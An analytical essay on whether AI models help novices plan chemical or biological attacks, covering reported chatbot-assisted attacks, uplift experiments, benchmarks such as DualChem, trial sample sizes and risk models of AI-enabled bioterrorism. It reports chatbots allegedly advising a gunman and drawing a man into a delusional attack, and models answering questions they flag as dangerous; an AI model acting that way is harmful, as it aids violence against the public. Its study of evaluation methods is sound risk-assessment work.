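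Brent and McKelvey's main human example is the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb for his attack in 2011. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, recounts that he had no real scientific training and learned largely from the internet. Written instructions were not enough, and he repeatedly had to choose between alternatives and solve unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques that researchers use with animal viruses. Their earlier draft, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), warned that better tests of AI models might already come too late to make a meaningful difference.

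Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes, takes the opposite view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She describes how the Soviet Union designed an anthrax weapon at one site and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, which took five years to produce it. The factory's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them, and then needed three more years to adapt the process to local conditions.

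She accepts that people can put some tacit knowledge into words, especially when they work side by side. But experts would not think to mention skills they use unconsciously, and a team can know things that no single member knows. She adds that AI instructions can contain critical errors that a novice would not recognise. Even correct instructions have to be adapted to the place where someone uses them.

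Neither example is a close match for a lone chemical attacker. The Soviet factory worked with living organisms, which are sensitive to handling and contamination, and was meant to supply a state's arsenal. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of Aum Shinrikyo, says in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas with chemical weapons an appropriately trained person can follow a recipe. That would make tacit knowledge a weaker barrier for a trained chemist, but it would be little help to a novice.

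The Norwegian case involved chemistry, but the weapon was a bomb, which does its damage by exploding. A chemical attack requires getting the poison to its victims. Al-Qaeda in Iraq ran into this problem in 2006 and 2007, when it added a toxic chemical to its bombs. The CIA officer who led operations against the bombers told Bergen that the blasts were killing people but the chemical was killing no one.

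The Norwegian is also a single case, which Brent and McKelvey chose because he succeeded. His case therefore can't be used to estimate how often self-taught bomb-makers succeed, whether that is one in three or one in a thousand.

The failures of rich organisations are just as hard to interpret. At its height, Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and could tax a population larger than New York City's, yet Bergen judges that its chemical weapons were relatively crude. A shortage of tacit knowledge could explain this, but so could air strikes, poor materials or a decision to focus on conventional weapons.

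Researchers could get better evidence by watching novices do a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty in three groups, one with written instructions, one with written instructions and a chatbot, and one with an experienced person beside them. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the group with the expert should do far better than the other two. If Brent and McKelvey are right, the chatbot should close most of the gap. The trial would have to last for weeks and allow repeated attempts, because the Norwegian succeeded by solving one problem after another, and controlled studies that give novices only a short session cannot test that.

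A count of self-taught attempts that included the failures would also help, although many failures never become public. Brent and McKelvey want benchmarks that test a model's guidance on every element of success, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to observe what scientists can do with AI in the laboratory. Her proposal is better suited to settling the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what happens when a person tries to use a model's guidance, and a benchmark measures only how well the model puts knowledge into words.

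### How attackers have used AI so far

Almost all the documented cases involve guns or explosives. The defence analyst Ryan Brobst, in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, cites the January 2025 bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, which law enforcement described as the first known use of ChatGPT to build an explosive device. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* reports that researchers have found at least five cases in which lone extremists consulted chatbots before attacks, in Singapore, Israel, Finland, Florida and Nevada.

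The alleged help was sometimes ordinary. A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and a year later the state's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT had aided him. According to Broadband Breakfast's *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year* (2026), the chatbot may have advised him on ammunition, timing and location. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT was responsible and said it had identified an account believed to be the gunman's and given the information to the police.

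Groups use AI too. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, and found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Members of Islamic State had trained them in person. Bergen notes that none of this involved weapons of mass destruction.

In these cases AI contributed knowledge and planning, and it is rarely clear what the attacker would have managed with a search engine alone. Brobst argues that easier access matters even when the information is already public, because people become more likely to use it. He also considers technical incompetence and poor logistics major causes of failed attacks. If so, better advice could make conventional attacks succeed more often.

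AI may also have given one man a motive for an attack. The family of a Florida man has sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot drew him into a delusion and sent him to attack a truck near Miami's airport in September 2025. No truck came, and he later died by suicide. Google said the conversations were part of a long role-play. If the family's account is right, the chatbot increased the number of attempts in the expected-harm formula without making any method of attack easier.

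None of these cases is a mass-casualty chemical attack. The closest is the foiled Indian ricin plot of November 2025, since ricin is a toxin and toxins legally count as chemical weapons. Alexe adds that the main suspect used the chatbot and search engines to research materials and possible suppliers, so he was seeking help with access. He was a doctor with accomplices and an Islamic State handler, so he was neither a novice nor a lone actor.

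There are also two alleged poisonings of single victims. Instapundit's *COVID scientist accused of using ChatGPT in alleged poisoning plot against rival* reposts a news report about a research scientist accused of poisoning a colleague after asking ChatGPT what amounts of certain laboratory chemicals were harmful. He had the training, and his job gave him access to toxic chemicals, so the chatbot could have lowered only the knowledge obstacle.

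In the other case, a man is suing OpenAI because he believes ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence. Even if both allegations are true, poisoning one acquaintance avoids most of the problems of scale and delivery that an attack on a hundred people would involve.

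The lack of a larger chemical case is what terrorism researchers would expect. Bergen cites work by Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, who found that terrorists usually favour technology that is accessible and reliable. AI could strengthen that preference by making shootings and bombings deadlier, which would give attackers less reason to turn to chemicals. Most of the harm AI adds could then come from conventional weapons, even if chemical attacks also become more feasible.

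## Measuring how much AI helps novices

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps novices is to give some of them a model and others only a search engine, then have judges compare what the groups produce. Nobody can run that experiment on a real chemical attack, so researchers have instead compared written attack plans, answers to test questions and harmless laboratory work. How much AI seemed to help depended heavily on which of these they compared.

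### An experiment with attack plans

Gupta and colleagues compared participants' plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The team came from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, and included Gary Ackerman, one of the compilers of POICN. They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered and 527 took part in the final study. The study used an AI model that its developer had not yet released.

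The 137 chemistry novices worked in three groups:

- 45 people planned with only a search engine, then came back for a second day and revised their plans with the model.
- 47 people planned with only a search engine and did not come back.
- 45 people had the model from the start and attended for one day.

The session lasted six hours on the first day and four on the second. All the chemistry participants worked from the same scenario, in which a lone attacker with little money wants to cause at least 100 casualties at a public event. They had to cover every stage, from getting materials to avoiding the police.

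This design measures two kinds of help. Gupta and colleagues compare the 45 plans written with the model against the 92 written without it to see whether the model helps people create a plan, which they call generative uplift. They also compare the revised plans with the same people's originals to see whether the model helps people improve an existing plan, which they call revisionist uplift.

At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism, crime or security then graded each plan. They did not know whether its author had used the model, and staff had removed accidental clues, such as mentions of the chatbot's advice. If two experts disagreed widely, another also graded the plan. The technical experts scored the accuracy and completeness of each stage on an 11-point scale and estimated its chance of success. The security specialists estimated the chances that the police would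 stop the attacker at each stage and that the non-scientific parts would work.

The experts had to judge each stage assuming that all the earlier stages had succeeded, so an assessor can multiply their estimates across the stages of an attack.

Gupta and colleagues counted a gain as "material" only if it passed two tests. First, it had to be statistically significant, meaning that a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time if the model had no effect. They used a stricter cut-off for each comparison, because a few of many comparisons will look significant by luck. Second, the gain had to be at least 10 per cent of the scale, which is 10 percentage points for a probability or one point on the 11-point scale. It had to pass both tests for new plans and again for revised ones.

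### Expert-level instruction without better plans

No measure in chemistry met this standard. The model did not materially improve the science in the plans, but the security specialists' scores rose for revised plans and came close to the threshold.

It is unclear how much of that rise the model caused. People who revised their plans had four more hours, and no group revised its plans without the model, so the comparison can't separate the model's help from the benefit of a second day. The security specialists put the chance of delivering the agent at 28 per cent for revised plans and 17 per cent for plans written with the model from the start. Since both groups had the model, the 11-point gap must come from something else, such as the extra time, thinking a plan through alone first, or chance.

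The model's teaching was nevertheless good. Experts rated 69 per cent of its chemistry instruction as at least equal to that of someone with a doctorate and experience in teaching non-experts, and the team had set the threshold for concern at 10 per cent. Nearly 98 per cent of the model-assisted chemistry plans also involved at least one conversation with technical instructions, but this test was easy to pass. A computer checked for one word from a list of instructional terms, such as "steps", and one from a list of technical terms, such as "gram", so even a conversation about baking bread could qualify.

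Experts rated 68 per cent of the model's instruction on radiological plans as expert-level, almost the same share as in chemistry, yet radiological planning was the only one of the four areas to show material uplift. The quality of the model's instruction was evidently a poor guide to whether novices who used it did better than people with a search engine. After the developer added safeguards, a repeat of the radiological test no longer found material uplift.

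There are at least two possible reasons good teaching did not lead to better chemistry plans. The search engine may have led people to equally good information, in which case a better model would make little difference to this kind of planning. Or the novices may not have made good use of what the model told them, in which case plans could improve as people get more used to working with AI, even if the models stayed the same. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

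### Gains that fall below the threshold

A threshold of 10 percentage points makes sense for ignoring trivial differences in expert scores, but it is very high for calculating expected harm. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 3 per cent to 12 per cent, expected harm would quadruple, but the gain would not count as material.

The same is true for single stages. Suppose that a model added 9 percentage points to the probability of each step in the four-step example, raising the probabilities from 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.59, 0.29, 0.39 and 0.19. Feasibility would rise from 0.3 to about 1.3 per cent, and expected harm from 9 to 38 casualties a year. None of the four steps would reach the threshold, and neither would the plan as a whole, because its probability would rise by only about one percentage point.

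Requiring a gain in both new and revised plans makes the standard even stricter. Gupta and colleagues are right that passing every test gives confidence that a gain is real, but a standard that reduces false alarms also misses more real gains. A developer deciding whether to release a model might prefer to accept more false alarms and miss fewer gains, since a false alarm leads to unnecessary safeguards but a missed gain means that no safeguards are added.

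### How the experts judged success

Gupta and colleagues also assessed whether the model-assisted plans were reliable enough to be dangerous. They averaged the technical experts' and the security specialists' probabilities separately, then compared the lower average with the shares of past chemical plots in POICN that had led to the use of an agent and to at least 100 casualties.

| | Technical experts | Security specialists | Past chemical plots |
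|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker delivers the agent | 11% | 23% | 55% |
| Attack causes mass casualties | 11% | 19% | 3% |
| Implied chance of mass casualties after delivery | about 100% | about 83% | about 5% |

On the technical experts' average figures, the plans failed the delivery test by a wide margin and easily passed the mass-casualty test. The last row, which follows from the two above it, implies that nearly every attacker who delivered the agent would cause mass casualties. Only about one use in twenty did in the historical record, which shows that something is wrong.

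Some difference is reasonable, because the attacker in the scenario, unlike many past attackers, wanted mass casualties and had chosen a public event. But even the more generous estimate for serious attacks, about 10 per cent, is far below 100. At that rate, an 11 per cent chance of mass casualties would require a 110 per cent chance of delivery, which is impossible. The experts' averages imply almost no chance that an agent would arrive as planned but harm few people, although al-Qaeda in Iraq had this problem with its chemical bombs.

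The wording of the question may have contributed. The instructions asked how likely the plan was to produce "the approximate scale and type of intended consequences", and gave disruption as an example alongside casualties. An expert could have read this as something easier than 100 casualties. The experts may also have formed one overall impression of each plan and given much the same number twice. The technical experts in biology did separate the two questions, putting delivery at 7 per cent and mass casualties at 2.6 per cent, perhaps because biologists think of infection as a further step that can fail, whereas chemists assume that a delivered poison will work.

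Correcting the estimate changes the outcome of the test. If the technical experts were right about delivery, and 5 to 10 per cent of deliveries cause mass casualties, the chance of mass casualties is between about 0.6 and 1.1 per cent, which is below the 3 per cent threshold.

The historical thresholds are also a doubtful standard for these plans. Past plotters picked their own methods, often simple ones, and many belonged to experienced organisations. The participants were novices who had to plan a specific attack chosen for them. They would probably deliver an agent less than 55 per cent of the time, so their failure to reach that rate is weak evidence that the model is safe.

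The reliability test also doesn't measure uplift, because it uses only plans written or revised with the model. Since the model made no material difference to the technical scores, plans written with only a search engine might well have passed the mass-casualty test too. If so, the result would be evidence of risk from information already online rather than from the model.

Inflated estimates can also have the opposite effect, making the threshold more sensitive than it seems. If experts overstate every probability tenfold, a true rise from 1 to 2 per cent will look like a rise from 10 to 20 per cent and reach the 10-point threshold. An assessor who suspects this can rely more on the ratio between the two groups' scores than on the difference between them, because multiplying both scores by the same amount doesn't change their ratio. This assumes that the experts overstated the probabilities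 for both groups by the same factor.

### DualChem

Graduates did considerably better with AI on a test of chemistry questions. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark, or standard test for AI models, that Scale AI built with CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre. It has 600 questions about laboratory chemistry whose answers could be used for legitimate research or for harm. Chemistry experts wrote the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them.

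FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government chose chemistry as the benchmark's subject. Scale kept the questions private because a model trained on them can score well without being more capable.

Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly on average. The best scored about 67 per cent. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, whose scores rose from about 32 per cent to about 48 per cent when they used a model.

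A gain of 16 points would easily exceed the 10 per cent of the scale that Gupta and colleagues required. But the two studies do not contradict each other, because their participants and tasks differed. Chemistry graduates know too much to count as novices in the planning experiment. They can ask precise questions and may notice wrong answers, so a model could help them more than it helps a beginner, but it could also help them less because they have less to learn.

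Taking a test also differs from carrying out a plan, because every extra correct answer raises a test score, while help with the easy stages of a plan does little if the bottleneck remains. DualChem's questions are also deliberately ambiguous, and they mostly test ordinary laboratory chemistry.

The meaning of the 32 per cent also depends on the comparison behind it. FedScoop explains uplift as the help that a model gives beyond a person's existing knowledge, so a search engine might have provided some of the 16 points just as well. Scale's announcement gives neither the number of participants nor a margin of error, so it is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its exact size.

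Graduates with a model's help scored slightly below the average model working alone and almost 20 points below the best one, which scored about 67 per cent. Anyone who copied the best model's answers would have matched its score, so the graduates must have used weaker models, asked poor questions or rejected good answers. In any of these cases, people could gain more from today's models by using them better.

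Scale also found that the models often identified the risk in the questions, and in most cases answered anyway. Sehwag had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but told FedScoop that "we actually don't see this dependency". For an assessor, a model's ability to recognise a dangerous topic is therefore a poor guide to whether a user can get help with it.

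### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

Researchers have studied biology more thoroughly than chemistry. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies of AI and these weapons. Nine are wholly or mainly about biology, including the three experiments in a real laboratory. Two biology studies from February 2026, which used models from the same period, show how much results can depend on the choice of task.

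Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult problems to solve on a computer ("in silico"). Ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions from six tests, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program but were new to biology, did longer tasks under one of these two conditions, with time limits of up to 13 hours.

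Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.6 to 6.9. On three of the four tests where the researchers could compare them, the novices with AI beat experts who had used only the internet. As with DualChem, the models alone often did better than the novices using them. On a test of solving problems in virology experiments, experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with AI 28 per cent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

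The fourfold gain partly reflects how hard the questions were. Several of the tests required participants to pick every correct statement from a list and reject every wrong one. A person guessing at random has a 1 in 16 chance of doing this with four statements and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance with ten. When people without AI get few answers right, a moderate rise in the score is a large proportional gain. The result is still strong evidence that AI helps novices answer expert questions. The models' usual safeguards did not prevent this, and about 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

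The advantage from AI nearly disappeared in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked.

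Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to be meaningful, since two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The models' mistakes explain part of this. For the DNA task, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might have spotted the errors, but these participants could not.

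Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI group lost some faith in the models, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

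The same trial showed signs of a smaller benefit. About 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

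### From a plan to an attempt

Hong and colleagues' results suggest caution about any study that stops at a written plan. The experts who graded the chemistry plans could look for errors, but they could only guess what would happen when a novice tried to follow them. Gupta and colleagues call this the most basic limitation of their work and say nobody can ethically remove it.

The experts' guess could be too high or too low. It is too high if they imagine an attacker with more tacit knowledge than the person who wrote the plan.

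The estimate is too low if participants could do more with extra time than their plans show. They had six or ten hours, while a real attacker might have months. Gupta and colleagues tried to allow for this by telling the experts not to mark plans down for brevity, but the experts could not give credit for ideas that participants had not yet had. A real attacker could also keep asking the model for help while carrying out the plan. Written plans don't capture that help, though AI may make the most difference by helping people recover from mistakes faster. In the biology trial, people with AI needed fewer attempts to grow cells.

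Participants in the laboratory trial worked in a fully equipped laboratory, with the right supplies in stock and no need to hide what they were doing. If access to materials is the main obstacle to a chemical attack, such a trial would not measure it.

Better instructions could also help more in chemistry than they did in this biology trial, if Danzig is right that chemical work is more like following a recipe. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, has named chemical synthesis as a skill that researchers could test with the same method. The researchers would have to choose harmless substances that are about as hard to make as dangerous ones.

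Both biology studies also used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Much stronger models have replaced them, and the errors that held back the DNA task may be among the first that newer models stop making. The trial is good evidence of how much those models helped those participants, but Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case.

### How many people a trial needs

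A finding of "no significant difference" is easy to misread as "no difference". A trial with too few participants can miss a real change, and this is much more likely when people rarely succeed without AI.

Suppose that 3 per cent of novices succeed at some task without AI and 4 per cent succeed with it. If everything else stays the same, expected harm also rises by a third, from 9 to 12 casualties a year in the four-step example. To detect the change, a researcher wants a low risk of a false alarm, usually 5 per cent, and a good chance of noticing a real effect, usually 80 per cent. (Statisticians call the latter the trial's power.) The number of people needed in each group is approximately

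**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The term in square brackets measures how much the results vary by luck. For a rise from 3 to 4 per cent, the formula gives about 5,300 people per group, or 10,600 in all.

The difference between the rates has the largest effect because the formula squares it. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people.

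| Success without AI | Success with AI | Relative increase | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.375% | a quarter | 94,000 |
| 3% | 4% | a third | 5,300 |
| 3% | 6% | double | 750 |
| 3% | 13% | more than fourfold | 110 |
| 30% | 40% | a third | 350 |

The top row shows the change from the four-step example, which would take thousands of years to show up in the historical record. An experiment would still need almost 190,000 participants to detect it. Even detecting the gain of 10 percentage points in the fourth row would take more people per group than the biology trial had.

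Recruiting on this scale is unrealistic. Gupta and colleagues got about one participant for every 13 people they invited. At that rate, a trial with 10,600 people would need around 140,000 invitations, and many more if only chemistry novices could take part. If each person spent as long in a laboratory as the biology participants did, they would spend about 1.7 million hours there in total.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, for which around 75 people per group would have been enough. The specialists and forecasters they surveyed expected 12 and 27 per cent. The true rates were so much lower that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

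The success rate of the group with AI was 0.79 times that of the group without it, but the confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with a model that cuts the success rate by about three-quarters and with one that multiplies it by 2.6. If a chemical trial produced the same interval and its task represented the whole attack, an assessor who started from 9 expected casualties a year could not rule out 23.

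The trial's result rules out very large effects, so it is no longer reasonable to believe that models from mid-2025 would let most beginners do this work. But the effects it doesn't rule out include every change that assessors of expected harm argue about.

A developer who wants to claim a model is safe should therefore say how large an increase the evidence rules out. This requires a different kind of trial, which tests whether the true increase is smaller than the largest acceptable one. If 3 per cent of people succeeded in both groups, a trial would need about 3,600 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out an increase of one percentage point, with a 5 per cent risk of wrongly passing a model that did cause such an increase.

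### Getting more from small trials

Researchers can reduce these numbers by measuring an outcome that depends less on luck than success or failure does. Gupta and colleagues used expert scores, which also distinguish a poor plan from a hopeless one. Suppose that the experts' probabilities for different plans typically differ from the average by 15 points. A study with 45 plans in one group and 92 in the other would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of about 8 points, or about 11 points after a correction for 20 comparisons. That is roughly the size of gain they had decided to count. Detecting a gain of one point would have taken more than 3,500 plans per group, even without the correction.

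Another option is to measure the intermediate steps. Active Site points out that its success rates for single tasks and smaller steps were often closer to 50 per cent, where a given relative change is much easier to detect. But progress on one step may not lead to success at the end. In the biology trial, people with AI were ahead on almost every step, yet one fewer of them finished than in the group without AI.

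An assessor also cannot multiply the success rates for each step to get the rate for the whole process. With AI, 16 per cent of participants succeeded at the DNA task and 18 per cent at producing the virus. (Only people who had grown cells successfully could try to produce the virus, so the 18 per cent already includes that task.) Multiplying the two gives about 3 per cent, but 5.2 per cent completed all the tasks. Without AI, the rates were 18 and 12 per cent, which multiply to about 2 per cent, but 6.6 per cent completed all the tasks. The numbers of people are small, but the gap probably arises because people who are skilled at one task tend to be skilled at the others. Multiplying the rates would also have suggested that AI helped, although a smaller share of participants completed all the tasks with AI than without it.

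Testing the bottleneck alone is probably the most efficient approach. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that evaluators identify the harm, the type of attacker, the tools the attacker already has and the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens. If AI raised step D in the four-step example by a third, from 0.1 to about 0.133, feasibility would rise from 0.3 to 0.4 per cent. A study of complete attempts would need about 55,000 people per group to detect that change, while a study of step D alone would need about 1,450.

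That is still about 19 times the size of each group in the biology trial. The method works only if researchers know which step is the bottleneck and can find a harmless task that resembles it. Participants would also have to be as skilled as the people who reach step D, who are probably more capable than the average novice.

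## Turning test results into changes in attack probability

A trial can show that an AI model helps more novices finish a task or raises their test scores, but neither result is a probability of attack. That probability also depends on how many people would try and whether they would get the materials and avoid the police, and the expected harm depends on how much damage a successful attack would do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* criticizes AI companies' safety policies for setting thresholds for what a model can do rather than for the resulting risk. Murray and colleagues add that a company that has not measured the risk cannot know how far its safeguards reduce it.

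Researchers have tried to link test results to the probability of an attack by modelling a whole attack, asking forecasters to estimate that probability, and asking experts what a given test score would mean for each step. Nearly all of this work concerns biology or cyberattacks.

### A model of epidemics caused by lone actors

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) estimates the yearly chance that a "lone wolf" deliberately causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. He counts groups of up to five people as lone wolves.

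He compares the present with a future in which AI has passed two tests. In the first, a three-month laboratory trial, the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus is 10 percentage points higher with AI. In the second, graduates write attack plans with AI's help, and judges rate the plans satisfactory. The table shows his inputs, with an arrow where he changes one for the AI scenario.

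| Input | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People per million who would try in a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
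| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Multiplying down each column and adding the three groups gives a yearly probability of about 0.16 per cent without the AI improvement and 1.1 per cent with it. Righetti's figures are 0.15 and 1.05 per cent, from a simulation that draws each input at random from a range. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000.

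The evidence is best for the first and last rows. Righetti bases the number of people on American degree statistics, scaled up to the world and reduced to those who could afford the equipment. He bases deaths on the sizes of natural epidemics.

The laboratory success rate depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles, so of every hundred who work for a month, only about eight would last a year. Experts he surveyed put a graduate's chance of success at 0.8 per cent after three months and 7 per cent after a year. Most successes would therefore come from the few who persist. AI would make a large difference only if it helped people who would otherwise stop after three to six months.

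The figures for practical obstacles apply only to people who could already make the virus, because they are probably more capable than average. Righetti's summary tables label these figures as the share "caught or stopped", but his calculation treats them as the share who succeed. He also gives the figure for graduates as 26, 33 and 50 per cent in different places. Using 50 per cent for both graduates and other people would raise the probability in the AI scenario from 1.1 to about 2.0 per cent.

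The least certain input is how many people would try. Righetti found about two comparable cases in 30 years among people with science degrees, a rate of 0.01 per million people a year. He also counted 32 attempts to assassinate American presidents in about 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million. That rate depends heavily on the population chosen. Dividing the same 32 attempts by the roughly 19 billion person-years Americans have lived since the Second World War gives a rate nearly fifty times lower. His final figure for graduates, 0.03, lies between his two estimates, and he allows for it being ten times too high or too low.

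### How much of the increase comes from the test

The laboratory trial in Righetti's scenario measures only one change in the table, the rise from 1 to 11 per cent among graduates. On its own, that change would raise the yearly probability from 0.16 to 0.47 per cent. The rest of the increase comes from his judgements about what else such a capable AI would do:

- If it also doubled the success rate of biologists with doctorates, the probability would reach 0.59 per cent.
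- If it also made other people ten times as likely to succeed, the probability would reach 0.69 per cent.
- If twice as many graduates and other people then tried, because success had become more likely, the probability would reach 1.1 per cent.

About two-thirds of the total increase therefore comes from effects that the trial would not measure. The judgements about these effects are reasonable, and leaving them out would assume that AI has no such effects, which is less plausible. But two assessors could accept the same trial result and still disagree by a factor of two about the final risk.

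The planning test does not change anything in the table. Righetti assumes that AI's help with practical obstacles would be cancelled out because the graduates who became capable only with AI would be less able, on average, than those who could have succeeded without it.

The AI improvement also changes which groups account for most of the risk. Without it, biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the attack probability, although they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people counted. With it, graduates and other people account for almost four-fifths, so a safeguard aimed at professional laboratories would no longer address most of the risk.

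### Two sets of figures

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a web page summarising the report, puts the rise in yearly probability at 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion in damage. The full report gives 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, 12,000 additional deaths and about $100 billion. Neither has a version date, but the full report is probably more recent because it cites work from as late as September 2025.

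The web page's percentages match the median answers of the 11 people who reviewed the model for Righetti. The web page gives fewer deaths than Righetti but more damage. Its figures work out to about $12 million per death, while Righetti uses $8.75 million.

The gap between 0.6 and 1.0 per cent is about as large as the effect of assuming that better odds double the number of people who try. It is also small compared with Righetti's 90 per cent range for the AI scenario, which runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent. The relative increase differs less between the two versions, at about sixfold in one and sevenfold in the other.

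Righetti also tested the effect of changing one or two inputs. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 if the share of graduates who make an attempt rises to one per million. With both changes, they exceed 100,000.

Righetti's death estimates are probably too low for calculating expected harm. The 2,000 deaths a year without the AI improvement and 14,000 with it are medians, the middle results of many simulations. Expected harm is the mean, which is much higher than the median when a few simulations produce very high death tolls. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed quantities, with the spread Righetti reports, the means are about 8,000 to 9,000 deaths a year without the improvement and 58,000 to 79,000 with it.

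The 11 reviewers were six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Some gave ranges that did not overlap, though their medians were close to Righetti's. The reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning before giving their own numbers, which weakens the support this agreement provides. The six experts' median estimate of the probability tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Medians of separate questions need not be consistent with each other, so it would be a mistake to combine them as if they came from one model.

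### Asking forecasters for the final probability

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked for the final answer directly. In 2025 it surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the experts' medians:

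| Condition | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of genetic material | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar. According to these forecasts, safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase that AI causes.

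Most respondents did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and the research group SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts then implied a 1.5 per cent risk for 2028, five times their unconditional figure.

Later forecasters did not draw that conclusion. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people for the institute after o3 had reached the virologists' level. The median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent. The two surveys are not fully comparable, because the respondents differed and the second also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. But people may expect an imagined test result to matter a lot, then change their forecasts very little when it happens. If so, forecasts that depend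 on a future test score will exaggerate its effect.

The 77 forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the forecasters put the probability at 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or more. These two groups' answers differ by a factor of at least 200, while the largest effect of AI in the earlier survey was a factor of five.

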